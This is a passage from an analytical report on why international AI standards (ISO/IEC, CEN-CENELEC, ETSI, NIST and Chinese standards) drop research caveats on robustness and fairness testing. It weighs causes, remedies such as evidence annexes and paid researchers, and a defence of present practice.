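The ten research papers that ISO/IEC cite in the robustness draft give another measure of delay. They date from 2016 to 2025. Counted by year of publication, their ages at the time of the draft were 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9 years, with a median of 3.5 and a mean of 3.7. One paper is undated, but its volume number places it in 2023. Without it, the median would be 4.

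These papers are fairly recent, and the newest came out about half a year before the draft, so a committee can take in new research quickly. But the warnings the drafters missed, from 2018 and 2019, are older than most of the papers they cited, so the problem was not that they relied on outdated research. The cited papers' ages cannot show how long a typical finding takes to reach a standard, because a bibliography leaves out every paper the committee overlooked.

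### Five explanations and the cases against them

The drafting rules explain why committees moved some doubts into introductions and recommendations, but they explain less well why other doubts disappeared. SC 42 used the phrase "under any circumstances" in a technical report, where nothing had to be verifiable. The rules also allowed Part 3 to define stability in terms of "specified perturbations".

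The influence of company members does not explain every case. It would lead to standards made up mostly of requirements that are comfortable for companies, and thresholds that providers set for themselves fit that pattern. But companies made up more than half of the organisations that drafted China's GB/T 45654, and that standard sets fixed thresholds that a company can fail to meet.

Outsiders cannot test the explanation properly in Europe because they do not have a reliable figure for the committee's size. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee. The Commission said only that the list of registered members had more than 200 names. The larger figure may include people working in the national committees.

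Hennessy and Mügge also describe an influence that can't be seen by counting members. They examined more than fifty documents, interviewed ten people off the record, and concluded that the EU has, by its own admission, intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, taking an active part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. This may help explain why the bias draft starts from the Charter of Fundamental Rights. SC 42 had no comparable client checking its robustness tests.

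Deadlines cause some of the damage, but not all of it. The October 2025 measures allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard before answering the comments on it, and ETSI left a reference to "the voluntary Code" in a European Standard, apparently in haste. But SC 42 had more than four years between the 2021 report and the 2025 draft to reconsider the phrase "any circumstances", and kept it. NIST published its benchmark guidance only two months after the large review, and the guidance still included many of the same doubts.

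Restricted access explains why mistakes last better than it explains why drafters make them. The British government's final code still requires systems to "withstand" attacks, even though the government consulted the public on it. JTC 21 drafted its text on bias behind closed doors and apparently kept the most important finding. Access can also come too late to help much. The Greek standards body posted the complete ISO/IEC robustness draft on its website after the working group had written the faulty passages.

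Disagreement among researchers does not seem to explain what the standards leave out, even though a committee can hardly report a consensus that does not exist. The clearest counterexample is the fairness proof, which has no heading in two ISO/IEC documents although nobody disputes the mathematics. The experts who reviewed benchmarks often disagreed when they coded the same papers, but NIST still adopted many of their doubts.

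The cases fit a combination of two conditions better than any single cause. A doubt tends to survive if drafters can turn it into an instruction and someone with influence wants to keep it. ETSI is an awkward exception, because it could easily have limited the duty to "withstand" attacks to those a company identifies, but did not. Perhaps nobody with influence asked for this limit, but outsiders cannot check.

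An exception shows that a cause doesn't explain every case, but the cause may still matter a great deal in others. A few chosen cases also can't show how common any of these losses is. In November 2025, Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards published or under development at SC 42, 56 at ETSI and 40 at JTC 21, with some overlap between the committees. The cases here involve well-known research and texts whose wording outsiders could read or at least partly reconstruct. Obvious losses were also more likely to attract attention.

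A fair estimate of how often important conditions are lost would need a random sample of requirements that rest on research. If reviewers checked 100 of them and found that 30 had lost an important condition, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 21% to 39%. The reviewers would first have to agree on what makes a condition important.

### Remedies and their costs

Tamponi and colleagues propose domain standards listing the perturbations that matter in each field, with their causes and possible countermeasures. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would maintain a repository of test methods and their limitations, and companies could propose additions. When researchers published a warning about a weak attack, the maintainers could add it without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

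The main drawback is the amount of work. If JTC 21 wrote versions of its ten subjects for only five sectors, it would have 50 more texts to produce. By the summer of 2026 it had finished one text. A repository also needs permanent staff. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already runs a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which Tamponi and colleagues describe as out of date. Companies would have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass. And because their contributions would only be informative, other companies could ignore an inconvenient warning.

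Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, favour a similar division, in which general standards define the tests and sector profiles set the thresholds. They see a further risk with this division, that the authorities for the sector and for digital technology may each assume the other is checking a particular safeguard.

Writing drafts in public, as NIST does in its Zero Drafts pilot, would help catch errors that a committee might miss. Comments become part of the public record, so researchers can point to a caveat they raised if it later disappears. But the first full draft came 16 months after NIST announced the pilot, and the committee's own work adds to that time. NIST hopes that a thorough draft will make agreement quicker.

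A public draft led by one agency may also have less authority abroad. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several ways for government institutes to help write standards. It rates a group of like-minded countries high on expertise and speed of response but low on legitimacy, and a worldwide group the other way round. The paper's ratings are judgements, but the trade-off is plausible.

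Paid places would address a problem that is well known in other fields. *Normative Approaches for Oral Health* reports that few academics attend dental standards meetings compared with manufacturers, partly because nobody funds their time and partly because standards do not name their authors. In the life sciences, developing an ISO standard often takes longer than a project researcher's contract lasts, according to *The need for standardisation in life science research*. *Setting off on the right path*, a paper on nanotechnology, notes that universities promote researchers for publications and new projects, which discourages them from spending years getting an existing method into a standard.

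Money need not be a serious obstacle. If the EU paid two researchers for each of JTC 21's ten subjects to work one day a week for three years, that would be 12 years of full-time work, or €1.2 million at an assumed €100,000 a year. The EU gives more than that to ANEC, the consumer organisation, in an average year. It is less clear whether paid researchers would change the text. Universities helped draft the Chinese standard, but its pass marks have no published source.

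Citing evidence for each requirement would take less work. CEN-CENELEC's *Scientific References in Standards* describes a first step, a 2024 project to give open access to the bibliographies of the standards the two bodies develop themselves, partly so that researchers can show funders that their work has had an effect. But a bibliography does not show which requirement relies on which paper, or under what conditions the paper's result held.

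A committee could put that information in an informative annex, together with any published objections. It could also label numbers that are conventions, such as the Chinese pass marks, as conventions. The annex would lengthen the standard and give members more to argue about. Someone would also have to read the papers, since a wrong citation can make a weak method look well supported. Reading the ten papers in the robustness draft might take one expert a week.

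Faster revision would limit the damage from any mistake that remained. Committees typically revise ISO/IEC standards every five years, although they can start sooner. If ISO/IEC publish Part 3 in 2027 and wait until 2032 to revise it, the papers it now cites will by then have a median age of 10.5 years. But each new edition obliges companies to change their tests and makes results harder to compare over time. In Europe, the Commission would also have to assess and cite every edition. Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeating a full evaluation can be prohibitively expensive, and they want standards to define which changes to a system require a repeat.

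Nobody knows which of these remedies works best. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, notes that no formal or shared method exists for measuring how AI standards affect innovation and trust. Lane recommends measuring before and after a change and using a comparison group. A standards body could test a requirement to cite evidence this way, by applying it to a randomly chosen half of its new projects and asking outside experts to count the errors in all the drafts.

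### The case for present practice

Defenders of the present system can reply that a standard exists to coordinate behaviour by giving developers, auditors and buyers a common procedure. On this view, it need not report the literature, just as a speed limit sign need not summarise research on accidents. Long lists of caveats could even make coordination harder. If every requirement came with several conditions, a company could argue that one of them did not apply, and two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

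Bisconti and Galisai make a practical version of this argument. Without standards, every provider would have to invent its own way to show that its system is adequate, and assessors would have to judge evidence that took a different form for each provider. They think standards let people compare systems, notice when one gets worse and hold providers to their promises, but they do not claim that standards make AI safe.

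An imperfect test can do all of this. Suppose a standard prescribes one fixed attack, and a model's error rate under it rises from 15% to 25% after an update. A better attack might produce a much higher rate for both versions, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how robust the model is. But the increase is a good reason to investigate, and the developer would have missed it without a fixed test.

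This defence is strong for conventions and procedures but weaker where a standard makes a claim about the world. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anybody would be mistaken if the committee had chosen differently. Nobody would have been mistaken if TC260 had set its mark at 92% instead of 90%. But a company that accepts the ISO/IEC draft's claim that low variance makes a model robust may be wrong about its own product. "Withstand" and "adequately achieves" raise the same problem, which becomes more serious when the law presumes that a system meeting the standard is acceptable.

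The definition of a standard in ISO/IEC Guide 2, which Lane quotes, supports both sides. The stated aim, the "optimum degree of order in a given context", is close to what the defenders say. A note adds that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology, and experience". The weakness of one-step attacks and the conflict between fairness measures are consolidated results by any reasonable reading, so a standard on those subjects should include them, although the note does not oblige a committee to mention every objection in the literature.

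Coordination and caveats are also easier to combine than the defence suggests. Bisconti and Galisai themselves propose that providers state how uncertain their results are and under what conditions the results are valid. Providers might also have to list the interactions they have not yet tested, with a schedule for testing them.
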